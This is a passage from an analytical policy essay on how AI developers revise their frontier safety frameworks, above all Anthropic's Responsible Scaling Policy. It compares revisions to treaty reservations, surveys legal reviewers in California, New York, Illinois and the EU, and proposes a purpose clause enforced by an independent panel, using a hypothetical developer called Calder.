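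OpenAI's 2025 revision removed the company's promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, leaving only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this change. Meta went further in March 2025, when it replaced the file containing its framework without changing the version number. The new file no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

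Developers failed to clearly identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The gap almost disappears if a mention of the general area counts as disclosure, so the typical problem is a vague announcement more than a missing one. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about what they have added.

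The 75 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent figure because the coding behind it was more consistent. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family first coded the entries under written rules. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Three fresh runs of the same model then repeated the work, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries for which any run gave a different code. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Their codes closely matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but matched much less well on whether the developer had announced the change (about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667).

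Related models can share the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is little evidence that the coding is correct. Zhu, the only human checker, also wrote the coding rules. Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, made all the models that did the coding. This could have biased the results, although the models showed Anthropic no obvious favour and counted 93 percent of the traced changes in version 3.0 of its framework as weakenings. The study also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which raises the total. Without these mixed cases, the share of changes counted as weakenings falls from 75 to 70 percent.

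The main limitation for the treaty test is that every change counts equally. Renaming a committee counts as one change if it alters who is responsible, and so does dropping a promise to pause. The two would be very different under Guideline 3.1.5, and counting changes cannot establish how many of the 230 touched an essential element.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, reached a similar conclusion after scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The study found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from retreat unless developers publish changelogs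 that explain their revisions.

One of their findings weakens the safeguards reading in particular. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words like "acceptable". Anthropic's old promise depended on that word. A developer that never defines it can accept more risk without changing the promise, so a reviewer who compares the two texts will find nothing to object to.

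### Eighty-six changes at once

Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. The company added 26 commitments, strengthened 4, and weakened, removed or relocated 56. Only 9 of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 survived without a material change. Anthropic's published account of the changes was by far the longest in the study, at more than 14,000 words, but it clearly identified only 28 of the 86.

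Imagine a reviewer who works through the old commitments one by one and asks of each change whether it defeats the purpose under the safeguards reading:

1. Anthropic no longer keeps a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The list had one entry, cyber operations. The reviewer approves the change because the company still has to test each notably more capable model.
2. Anthropic drops the rule that a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a combined measure of computing power and better methods, triggers a full assessment. It will report on risks every three to six months instead. The reviewer approves this because the company must still produce a written case that it has dealt with the risks once a model can do the work of a junior researcher.
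3. That written case becomes a recommendation to the industry, at a higher threshold. The reviewer approves this too, since Anthropic must still stop if its safeguards are inadequate.
4. Anthropic removes the general duty to stop.

Each approval relies on a commitment that the same revision weakens or removes. The reviewer mistakenly judges each clause as if the rest of the document were unchanged, when Anthropic changed nearly all of it on the same day. The reviewer would probably reject the change to the pause commitment, but would already have approved the loss of much that surrounded it. If Anthropic had kept the pause commitment and cut everything else, a clause-by-clause review might have found nothing wrong.

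Treaty law has the same problem with groups of reservations, and the guidelines do not solve it.

Suppose Anthropic builds a model that dramatically speeds up AI research. Under version 2.2 of its safety framework, the company would have needed at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the model, and a written case that it had mitigated the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Under version 3.0, that level of security is a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic itself must run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse detailed logs of its AI development, test the model's behaviour systematically, and publish a risk report that at least one outside expert reviews. If it wants to proceed partly because rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

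The new duties, some of which have no equivalent in version 2.2, would tell the public much more about the model. But Anthropic could meet all of them and still use the model without security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing it. The revision as a whole therefore fails under the safeguards reading, more clearly than any single change except the loss of the pause. Under the overall-risk reading, the extra information might make up for the lost restrictions if governments and other developers act on it.

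Weakening can also accumulate from one edition to the next. Anthropic's promise to pause changed in stages:

- **September 2023:** Anthropic would pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models outgrew its ability to follow the required safety procedures. According to GovAI, the only exception based on competitors was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe.
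- **October 2024:** The general promise became a duty to reduce interim risk promptly to acceptable levels, and the company could use faster substitutes that gave the same assurance. The exception now covered any developer that passed a threshold without equivalent protections and created a serious risk.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic would delay only if it was clearly ahead or if all its close competitors had strong safety measures.

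The 2024 change to the pause commitment looks modest, and a reviewer might well have approved it. Zhu found no mention of it in Anthropic's account of that edition. But the 2024 change made the 2026 change easier to defend, because Anthropic's supporters could then say the commitment had always been conditional. Version 3.0 retreats much further from the 2023 text than from version 2.2.

A reviewer could avoid this by taking only the purpose from the first edition and asking whether the newest edition as a whole still serves it. This makes more sense than always comparing a new edition with the whole of the first, because the first edition also contained mistakes. For example, Anthropic found that assessing its models every three months made staff hurry through tests they should have been improving, and it was right to lengthen the interval.

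The 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used could help compare a framework's first and newest editions, because a developer cannot rewrite them when it rewrites its framework. Scoring both editions on every criterion would reveal losses that no single revision made obvious. The total score could mislead, however. The criteria measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and a developer that dropped a pause commitment could regain the points by promising more reports.

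## Who could strike down a revision today

The reviewer who judged those revisions was hypothetical, but several real bodies can question a developer about a change to its safety framework, criticise the change publicly or fine the company for handling it badly. None of them has a clear power to void the change and restore the old text. A developer's board can block a revision before it takes effect, and the European Commission can demand safeguards regardless of what the developer has promised in its framework, but neither power is quite the same as a court's power to strike out a treaty reservation.

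### Inside Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic gives the directors no standard to apply, so they do not have to find that a change serves the policy's purpose or keeps the company's models as safe as before.

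The board is more like Arvia's parliament than an objecting state or a court, because it is part of the party that made the promise. Directors who regret a revision can adopt another, but that replaces the earlier revision without ruling it invalid. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps propose changes, also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means.

Anthropic must consult the Trust on a revision but does not need its agreement. The Trust's firmer powers concern the company's risk reports. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the Trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust could also act against a revision indirectly. Anthropic designed it to elect, in time, a majority of the directors, so trustees who strongly opposed a revision could eventually replace the directors who had approved it.

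The outside reviewers receive a nearly unredacted risk report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within thirty days. They cannot have a financial interest in the company. They assess the report's reasoning, its redactions and the level of risk, but not changes to the policy. A reviewer could still criticise the effects of a weaker safeguard, because each report must discuss noteworthy changes in the company's protections. The reviewers' closest equivalent in treaty law is a treaty body such as the Human Rights Committee. Under the International Law Commission's Guide, a state must at least consider a treaty body's assessment, but nothing in version 3.4 obliges Anthropic to answer its reviewers.

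About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Reviewers could confirm that the board voted on a revision and that the changelog recorded it, but they could not judge whether the revision was compatible with the policy's purpose, because the review excludes "substantive outcomes".

Two sentences in version 3.4 come closer to a standard for judging changes:

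- Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making the goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them.
- If it changes a protection described in a risk report, it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that a lasting change does not significantly increase risk.

The sentence on the roadmap concerns the company's motive and resembles the rule against arbitrary revocation. The sentence on protections concerns the effect of a change, so it is closer to the object and purpose test. But Anthropic applies these rules only to its goals and practices, and it judges its own efforts. If the rule on protections had covered the policy itself in February 2026, the directors would have had to ask whether dropping the pause commitment made a catastrophe more likely.

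### California's duty to explain

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

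The Act does not define "material" or specify what a justification must contain. Calder could justify a change by writing that its old test measured nothing useful or that its rivals were moving faster. The Act does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Calder would therefore take a legal risk if it invented a reason, but not if it honestly gave a weak one.

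If Calder's second edition includes a paragraph that honestly gives the reasons for the change, Calder has done everything California requires of a revision. It must then comply with the new edition, which only requires it to "consider" holding back a dangerous model.

The Act also lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and security. These look a little like essential elements. If Calder deleted everything about safeguards, its framework would no longer comply. But a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so Calder could weaken a promise about safeguards to "we will consider it" and still comply.

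Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The Act does not authorize anyone to cancel a revision. The legislature knew how to provide for court orders, since the same Act lets an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger ask a judge for one. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes the bill as a "light-touch approach" based on transparency.

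California's separate law on unfair competition allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. The attorney general might try to use it to make a developer publish a missing justification for a revision. Even if this worked, the revision would remain in force.

#### When the old edition still counts

The earlier text has some force, because a developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a penalty. If Calder releases a model in March that its framework required it to hold back, and rewrites the framework in April, the attorney general can still sue over the March release.

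The thirty-day period makes the case harder to judge if Calder releases the model before publishing its revision. Suppose it adopts the revision privately on 1 March, releases the model on 2 March and publishes the revision on 30 March. Calder would say that it complied with the framework in force and published on time. The attorney general could answer that the duty to comply applies to the published framework, which was still the old one on 2 March. The Act does not settle this. Even if the attorney general is right, the old edition binds Calder for at most a few extra weeks. Anthropic avoids the problem by promising to publish each new edition of its policy on or before the day it takes effect.

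#### Which document is the framework?

A developer may also have more than one such document. In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic explains that it deals with the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". Zhu found one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, with a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In that framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update, almost exactly as the Act requires.

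If only this second document counts in law, removing the pause commitment from the Responsible Scaling Policy was not a modification that California regulates, and breaking that policy would not by itself be a violation. But the Act defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that definition too. The Act does not specify whether a developer with two such documents may choose which one the law covers. If it may, it can limit its legal duties to those in a modest document and freely revise the better-known one.

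### New York's rules and Illinois's auditors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the text, repeats California's thirty-day duty almost word for word. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The Act creates no right for private citizens to sue.

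New York, by contrast, created a rulemaking office within its financial regulator. The office may add reporting and publication requirements that serve safety and transparency, consistent with the "underlying purpose" of the Act. The legislature therefore wrote a purpose standard, but it limits the regulator rather than the developer and refers to the statute's purpose.

The power could still be useful. The Act gives the example of requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office, and the office could probably also require a list of every material change. Zhu argues that the existing laws lack such a requirement, since a justification explains why a framework changed but only a list shows what changed. People cannot contest changes they have not noticed, and developers failed to identify about two-thirds of the material changes in the revisions they described. A rule cancelling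 revisions would be much harder to defend as a reporting requirement.

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will also forbid large developers to build or operate frontier models in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is the closest either state comes to requiring a licence, but the two laws specify that the statement contain the company's identity, owners, addresses and contacts. Neither law makes the statement depend on the quality of the safety framework.

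The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frameworks from 1 January 2028, with the same thirty-day justification, and a yearly independent audit. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The auditor can see all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls. Within thirty days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

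An auditor could compare Calder's two editions, find that Calder had removed a biological test without publishing a reason, and report this as a deviation from the Act. In the report, the auditor would describe the deviation, explain Calder's rationale and recommend better procedures. If Calder had published a reason, the auditor would have no mandate to decide whether it justified removing the test. The Human Rights Committee had far less access to the governments it monitored, but it could declare a reservation incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

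Employees may know more than the auditor about why a developer changed its framework. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions.

### The European Commission

The European Union comes closest to a purpose standard. Developers that sign its code of practice must maintain a safety framework and send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. At least once a year, and sooner if they have reason for doubt, they must also assess whether the framework is still adequate for their models' systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale.

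Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

Adequacy resembles the object and purpose test because both concern whether a document can still do its job. A reviewer assessing adequacy compares the framework with the current danger, while one applying the treaty test compares the new edition with the purpose of the old one, so their results can differ. Calder could weaken an unusually strict framework and still have an adequate one. It could also leave its framework unchanged for three years and fall below the adequacy standard because its models had become more dangerous. Adequacy is probably the better test for public safety, but it does less to protect people who relied on a particular promise.

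Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these developers. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million. New York's largest penalty for a repeated violation is a hundredth of that.

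The Commission could therefore tell Calder that promising to "consider" a delay is not enough, and that it must keep a dangerous model off the European market until the safeguards work. In practice, this would hold Calder to its first edition's commitment again, at least in Europe. But the legal duty would come from the AI Act and the Commission's decision, not from Calder's old promise, so Calder could comply by writing a third edition that met the standard in a different way.

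Of the candidates, the Commission most resembles a court with binding authority over a treaty, and the EU's courts can review its decisions. A developer can leave the code of practice, but it cannot leave the AI Act without giving up its European customers. The Human Rights Committee lacked this advantage when Trinidad and Tobago left the complaints procedure.

### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the US federal ban on deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. If Calder kept advertising that it holds back unsafe models after its second edition had dropped that promise, the agency could act. But Calder could comply by announcing the change clearly and correcting its advertising, because the law addresses a mismatch between what a company claims and what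 it does.

An older case against Gateway Learning, which sold a reading programme for children, goes further. The company had promised customers that it would not share their personal information, but then revised its privacy policy to allow sharing and applied the new version to information it had already collected. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that applying the revision retroactively was unfair. The settlement barred the company from sharing information collected under the old policy unless the customers expressly agreed.

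The old text therefore remained in force for the people who had relied on it. This is the best American precedent for holding a company to an earlier edition, though a settlement binds only the company that signs it. It would be difficult to extend to safety frameworks because Gateway's customers had given the company something under the old promise, and the company still held it. A business that bought a long subscription to Calder's models because of its framework might make a similar argument. People who would die in a biological attack could not, because they are not Calder's customers and gave it nothing.

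### Voluntary schemes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No single company can rewrite this promise when it revises its framework, so a reviewer could use the promise as outside evidence of what frameworks are for. The promise supports the safeguards reading of Anthropic's policy better than much of the company's drafting history does.

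The Seoul commitments are a weak basis for striking down a revision. Each developer sets its own thresholds, and the commitments create no court, committee or procedure for objections. A government that thinks a revision breaks the commitments can complain, but they give it no special standing to do so.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 includes more oversight mechanisms. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

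The accord is only "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), although it leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor hired under the accord may find that a change has weakened a company's controls, and a bad report could embarrass the company or alarm its investors. But the auditor could not void the change, because the company has no legal duty to obey the auditor.

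### What voiding would require

For a ruling that a revision is void to have legal effect, three things must be in place:

1. The developer has a binding duty to follow its framework, so that it matters which edition is in force.
2. A reviewer has jurisdiction to decide whether the revision is valid, under a stated standard.
3. A rule brings the earlier text back into force when the revision falls.

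The table compares the candidates on these points.

| Candidate | Binding duty? | What it can decide | Can it restore the old text? | Nearest treaty decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Only under company rules | Whether to adopt a revision | Only by adopting it again | The reserving state's own parliament |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | No | Whether a risk report is sound | No | A treaty body |
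| Attorneys general of California and New York | Yes (New York from 2027) | Whether to sue over missing documents, false statements or broken commitments | No | A depositary checking documents, but able to seek fines |
| Auditors in Illinois | Yes, from 2028 | Whether the developer complied | No | A treaty body with a narrower mandate |
| European Commission | Yes, under the AI Act | Whether risks are under control | No, but it can require similar safeguards | A court with binding authority |
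| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, not to deceive customers or treat them unfairly | Whether to act against a deceptive or unfair practice | Perhaps for customers who relied on it | None |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No | Whether controls are sound | No | A treaty body |

The state laws impose the binding duty, and the Commission has the strongest jurisdiction. No candidate has a general rule for restoring the earlier text.

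Treaty law hardly needs such a rule, because the treaty's text survives a reservation. But a new edition of a framework replaces the old one, so if a reviewer voids the new edition and nothing else happens, Calder has no framework at all, which would break California law.

American courts face the same problem when they strike down government regulations. In *Paulsen v. Daniels* (2005), a federal appeals court held that invalidating an agency's rule brings back the rule previously in force. A legislature could extend this principle to safety frameworks with one sentence of statute, though applying it to a particular case would be harder.

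If a reviewer had voided version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in December 2026, version 2.2 would have returned, with its pause commitment. But Anthropic had by then published four further editions that built on version 3.0. The risk reports, the outside reviews and the Trust's new powers over them would have lost their basis. The reviewer could have tried to restore only the pause commitment to the current edition, but that commitment depended on security standards and danger thresholds that version 3.0 had replaced or turned into recommendations for the industry. The reviewer would have had to restore or rewrite those as well.

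The reviewer would also have to decide what happens to models released between the revision and the ruling. If the old text applies retroactively, the developer may have broken rules it reasonably believed it had repealed. If the old text applies only from the date of the ruling, a developer gains by revising its framework and releasing a model before anyone can object. The dissenting judges of 1951 raised a similar question about treaties.

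Someone must also have a copy of the earlier text. Anthropic keeps old editions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on its website, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the portal that hosts the framework. Zhu could not retrieve three known versions of developers' frameworks, and found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number or address. California requires developers to keep redacted information for five years, but does not require them to keep superseded editions available.

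Finally, restoring the old text achieves little if the developer can immediately adopt the same revision again. In treaty law, the rule on late reservations lets other parties stop a state from doing this. Calder's framework has no other parties, so the ruling would have to bar Calder from repeating the change.

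## Writing the test into a framework, and the objections to doing so

No existing reviewer can clearly void a revision and restore the old text, but a developer could create one by writing the power into its framework. Suppose Calder includes this clause in its first edition:

1. This framework exists to ensure that Calder detects a dangerous capability before any of its models reaches it, and goes no further until its safeguards meet the standard in Annex A. This applies whatever other developers do.
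2. Calder may change the framework, but not in a way that is incompatible with this purpose. A change is incompatible if it affects a commitment the purpose depends on and, together with earlier changes, seriously reduces Calder's ability to achieve the purpose. A new interpretation of a commitment counts as a change.
3. Calder may change this clause, or withdraw the framework, only on twelve months' public notice. It may not combine a change to this clause with any other change.
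4. For every change, Calder will publish a marked-up text, a list of the commitments affected and its reasons.
5. A panel of three decides whether a change is compatible. Calder's board, its employees and the national AI safety institute each appoint one member for a single five-year term. Calder pays the panel's costs in advance.
6. Any employee, customer, public authority or non-profit research group may challenge a change within 60 days of publication. The panel may examine a change on its own initiative at any time.
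7. The challenger must identify a weakened commitment and explain why the purpose depends on it. Calder must then show that the change is compatible.
8. If nobody challenges a change within 60 days, it takes effect, but silence does not make it compatible. A change that weakens a duty to stop training or hold back a model always needs the panel's written approval.
9. The old text applies during those 60 days and, after a challenge, until the panel rules. The panel has 60 days to rule. Changes that only strengthen commitments take effect at once, and the panel may provisionally allow an urgent change.
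10. An incompatible change has no effect, and the old text continues to apply. Calder may not adopt substantially the same change again without new evidence.

### The reasons for each choice

Paragraph 1 is meant to be broad enough that some changes pass, but not so broad that almost all do. Moving a publication deadline would plainly pass, but abolishing the tests would plainly fail. Annex A should give the tolerable risk in figures, such as the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. Stelling and colleagues argue that stating the tolerance as a probability and a severity makes later weakening visible.

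The last sentence of paragraph 1 rules out the defence that a rival is just as dangerous. Anthropic took a similar position in a footnote to its 2023 policy. The footnote allowed the company to lower a model's safety level if dangerous information became more widely available, unless other companies' language models were the cause.

Unlike a state making a reservation to a treaty, Calder can edit the statement of purpose. If that were as easy as any other edit, Calder would change the purpose first and then make the change that the test would otherwise have voided. If Calder could never change the purpose, it would have to abandon the framework once it had outgrown that purpose. Paragraph 3 therefore allows Calder to change the purpose, but requires the change to be slow and separate from any other. The same notice period applies to withdrawal, so that Calder cannot leave the framework the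 day after an adverse ruling.

Paragraph 2 covers two ways around the test. It counts earlier changes, so Calder cannot drop a promise in five small steps, and it also applies to reinterpretation. Under guideline 2.3.3 in the Centre for International Law's text of the Guide, a state may not reduce its duties by reinterpreting an old reservation. A developer has more room to do this. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, provided that the company's chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer would settle any unintended ambiguity.

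The Guide only recommends that a state give reasons for a reservation, "to the extent possible". Paragraph 4 requires reasons, along with a marked-up text and a list. Zhu tested how much a marked-up text helps by tracing all 61 commitments from version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy to version 3.1. Five had changed materially, and the marked-up text showed all five. A reader with only the changelog and version history would have missed two or learned too little about them. But a marked-up text shows serious and stylistic changes in the same way, so readers also need the list.

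Treaty law often has no common judge, but paragraph 5 supplies one. The clause has to name the body, because a vague reference can easily become meaningless. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's 2025 edition replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Calder could borrow the independence rules that Anthropic set for the outside reviewers of its risk reports. These rules exclude people with family or romantic ties to anyone at the company, and teams that depend entirely on AI developers for their income.

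States seldom object to each other's reservations, so paragraph 6 gives the right to challenge a change to people who know more or care more. Employees may know why Calder made a change. Some non-profits already look for such changes; Zhu mentions the Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Paragraph 6 leaves out rival developers because they could profit from delaying Calder, although a rival that is also a customer could still bring a challenge.

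The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is poor. Under the overall-risk reading, the removal of Anthropic's pause commitment probably passed because an objector could not prove harm. Under paragraph 7 it would probably fail, because Anthropic could not prove the absence of harm. The developer has the better information and wants the change, so it should bear the risk of poor evidence. The challenger's initial duty is meant to keep out frivolous complaints.

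The twelve months that states have to object would be too long for a safety framework. With a twelve-month wait, all five of Anthropic's 2026 editions would have been pending at the same time. Sixty days is enough to read one document with its changes marked.

Under paragraph 8, the effect of silence depends on the type of change. If nobody objects to an ordinary change, it takes effect, but the lack of objection does not make it valid. Silence works in much the same way between states. The most important changes need express approval, as reservations to an international organisation's founding treaty normally do.

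Paragraph 9 avoids most of the difficulty of restoring an old edition, since the old text stays in force while a challenge is pending. The difficulty returns if the panel examines a change years after it took effect. Calder could also lose time if the panel ruled late. The clause could let a change take effect when the panel misses its deadline, but then an overworked panel would approve changes by default.

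Paragraph 10 keeps the earlier text in place, as happens when a state opposes a widened reservation. The clause sets no fine for proposing an incompatible change. Similarly, under guideline 3.3.2, a state incurs no international responsibility for making an impermissible reservation. A penalty would give Calder a reason to disguise its changes.

A company could break its promise to obey a panel. But if Calder ignored a ruling, California's attorney general could argue that Calder had violated its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

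### From every fourfold to every sixteenfold increase

Calder's first edition requires a test for dangerous capabilities each time the computing power used to train its models grows fourfold. Calder now wants to test only at every sixteenfold increase. The table shows when each rule would require a test as compute grows 256-fold.

| Compute, relative to the last test | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | Total |
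|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | Test | Test | Test | Test | 4 |
| New rule | None | Test | None | Test | 2 |

The totals follow from 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 and 16 × 16 = 256. The case would go through the clause as follows:

1. On 1 March, Calder publishes the change, marks it in the text and gives its reasons. Each test occupies a team for weeks, and the recent ones found nothing. The fourfold rule stays in force.
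2. On 20 March, an employee challenges the change. She points out that it weakens the trigger for testing, and that Calder cannot detect a capability in time if it tests too late.
3. Calder must now show that the change is compatible. It argues that two careful tests find more than four hurried ones. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024 when it began testing every six months instead of every three.
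4. The panel has until 19 May to rule.

The panel should look at the gap between tests, not the number of tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy combined a fourfold interval between tests with a sixfold safety buffer, so its tests were supposed to give a warning when a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Suppose Calder has the same buffer. On the table's scale, its tests first give a warning at 17, and models become dangerous at 102.

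Under either rule, the test at 16 finds nothing. Under the old rule, the next test, at 64, gives a warning, and Calder stops well short of 102. Under the new rule, the next test is at 256, when the model has had two and a half times the compute at which it became dangerous. In general, Calder can be sure of a warning in time only if the buffer is larger than the interval.

The narrow purpose in paragraph 1 is to detect a dangerous capability before a model reaches it. Calder cannot reliably do this with a sixteenfold interval and a sixfold buffer, so the panel rules the change incompatible and the fourfold rule remains in force.

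Suppose the purpose clause at the start of the document had instead read "to manage catastrophic risks from Calder's models responsibly". Calder would still test its models and require safeguards, and it could spend the time it saved on better security. The panel would probably accept this as one responsible way to manage the risks, and the same change would then pass.

Calder could still propose replacing the fourfold interval after a ruling against it. A sixteenfold interval with a twentyfold buffer would ensure that even the latest possible warning came before the danger. This would cause more false alarms, because much weaker models would trigger the tests. Calder would also need evidence that its tests provided the twentyfold buffer. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer,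 and that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

The rest of the framework matters too. If Calder also tested every six months and its compute grew fourfold each year, it would test at every doubling anyway. The longer interval would then make little difference, so the panel should allow it.

### Objections

Calder's lawyers might object that nobody can comply with a standard as vague as "incompatible with the purpose". International lawyers have argued about the phrase since 1951, and a developer planning a two-year training programme needs to know its duties beforehand. The objection is right about broad purposes, which would leave the panel with little more than its own judgement. It is much weaker against a purpose that can be checked with figures, as the interval could be. Calder could also ask the panel for an opinion before publishing a change. Some cases would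 remain uncertain, but existing frameworks are also imprecise. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as a pause.

A second objection is that the clause would freeze rules that need to change as evidence arrives. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. But most of what a developer learns concerns tests, thresholds and procedures, and Calder could keep changing these. The clause would probably have allowed Anthropic's move to testing every six months, because hurried tests detect less.

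The delay would be a real drawback. Anthropic's editions of April, May and July 2026 took effect between 27 and 43 days apart, so a developer working at that pace under the clause would often publish a new edition before the last one applied. Some changes would not have to wait, such as version 3.2, which only strengthened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers. But a change like the one in version 3.3, which redefined a threshold for chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat better, could be held up for months if someone challenged it.

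Flexibility also hurts people who relied on the old promises, as the blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer that wants people to rely on its promises has to accept some limit on changing them.

The clause might also block a revision that weakens one promise but improves safety overall. This objection is weaker because the panel looks at the framework's purpose rather than at each promise separately. For example, Calder could replace its pre-release tests with continuous monitoring during training if the monitoring detected dangerous capabilities at least as early.

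That answer fails when the improvement serves a different purpose. Suppose Calder gives up its duty to stop but promises to publish detailed reports, which it believes will lead governments to regulate the whole industry. Even if Calder is right, the panel must reject the change, because reports do not prevent further training of a dangerous model. Calder could change the purpose on a year's notice, or ask the panel to allow an urgent change provisionally. If the panel refused, the clause would have made the world less safe for that year. This is the most serious objection, and better drafting cannot remove it. A promise that a developer can drop whenever it expects a better result from something else offers little protection, since a developer under commercial pressure will often expect one.

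Developers can avoid the test by stating an undemanding purpose or publishing no framework. In 1951, the International Court of Justice faced a similar choice between wide membership and an intact text. Californian law now requires the largest developers to publish a framework, but nothing obliges them to adopt a clause like this one or to state a demanding purpose. A legislature could require both. Without such a law, public comparison is the best hope, since a purpose such as "to support responsible innovation" would look weak beside Calder's. Developers already make stronger promises than anyone requires. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would score 54 percent, three times the median. No company has done so, and those with the most to hide would be the last to adopt the clause.

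The last objection is that a panel the developer appoints and pays may defer to it. Anthropic's board chose the first members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, although the Trust was designed to be financially independent. A reader commenting on the same post doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. Even so, the Trust is more than most developers have, since ten of the twelve in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored zero for having an oversight body outside the board.

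The clause reduces the problem because Calder appoints only one of the three members, cannot reward any of them with a second term, and has already paid for their work. The members of the Human Rights Committee are also elected by the governments they monitor, and the Committee has still ruled against those governments. But more than a hundred states vote in those elections, whereas Calder appoints its member alone and employs the people who choose the second. If the safety institute wanted Calder's cooperation for its own research, the third member might also be cautious about ruling against Calder. A public body with power to appoint the whole panel would be safer, but creating one would require a law.

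### A fixed list of promises

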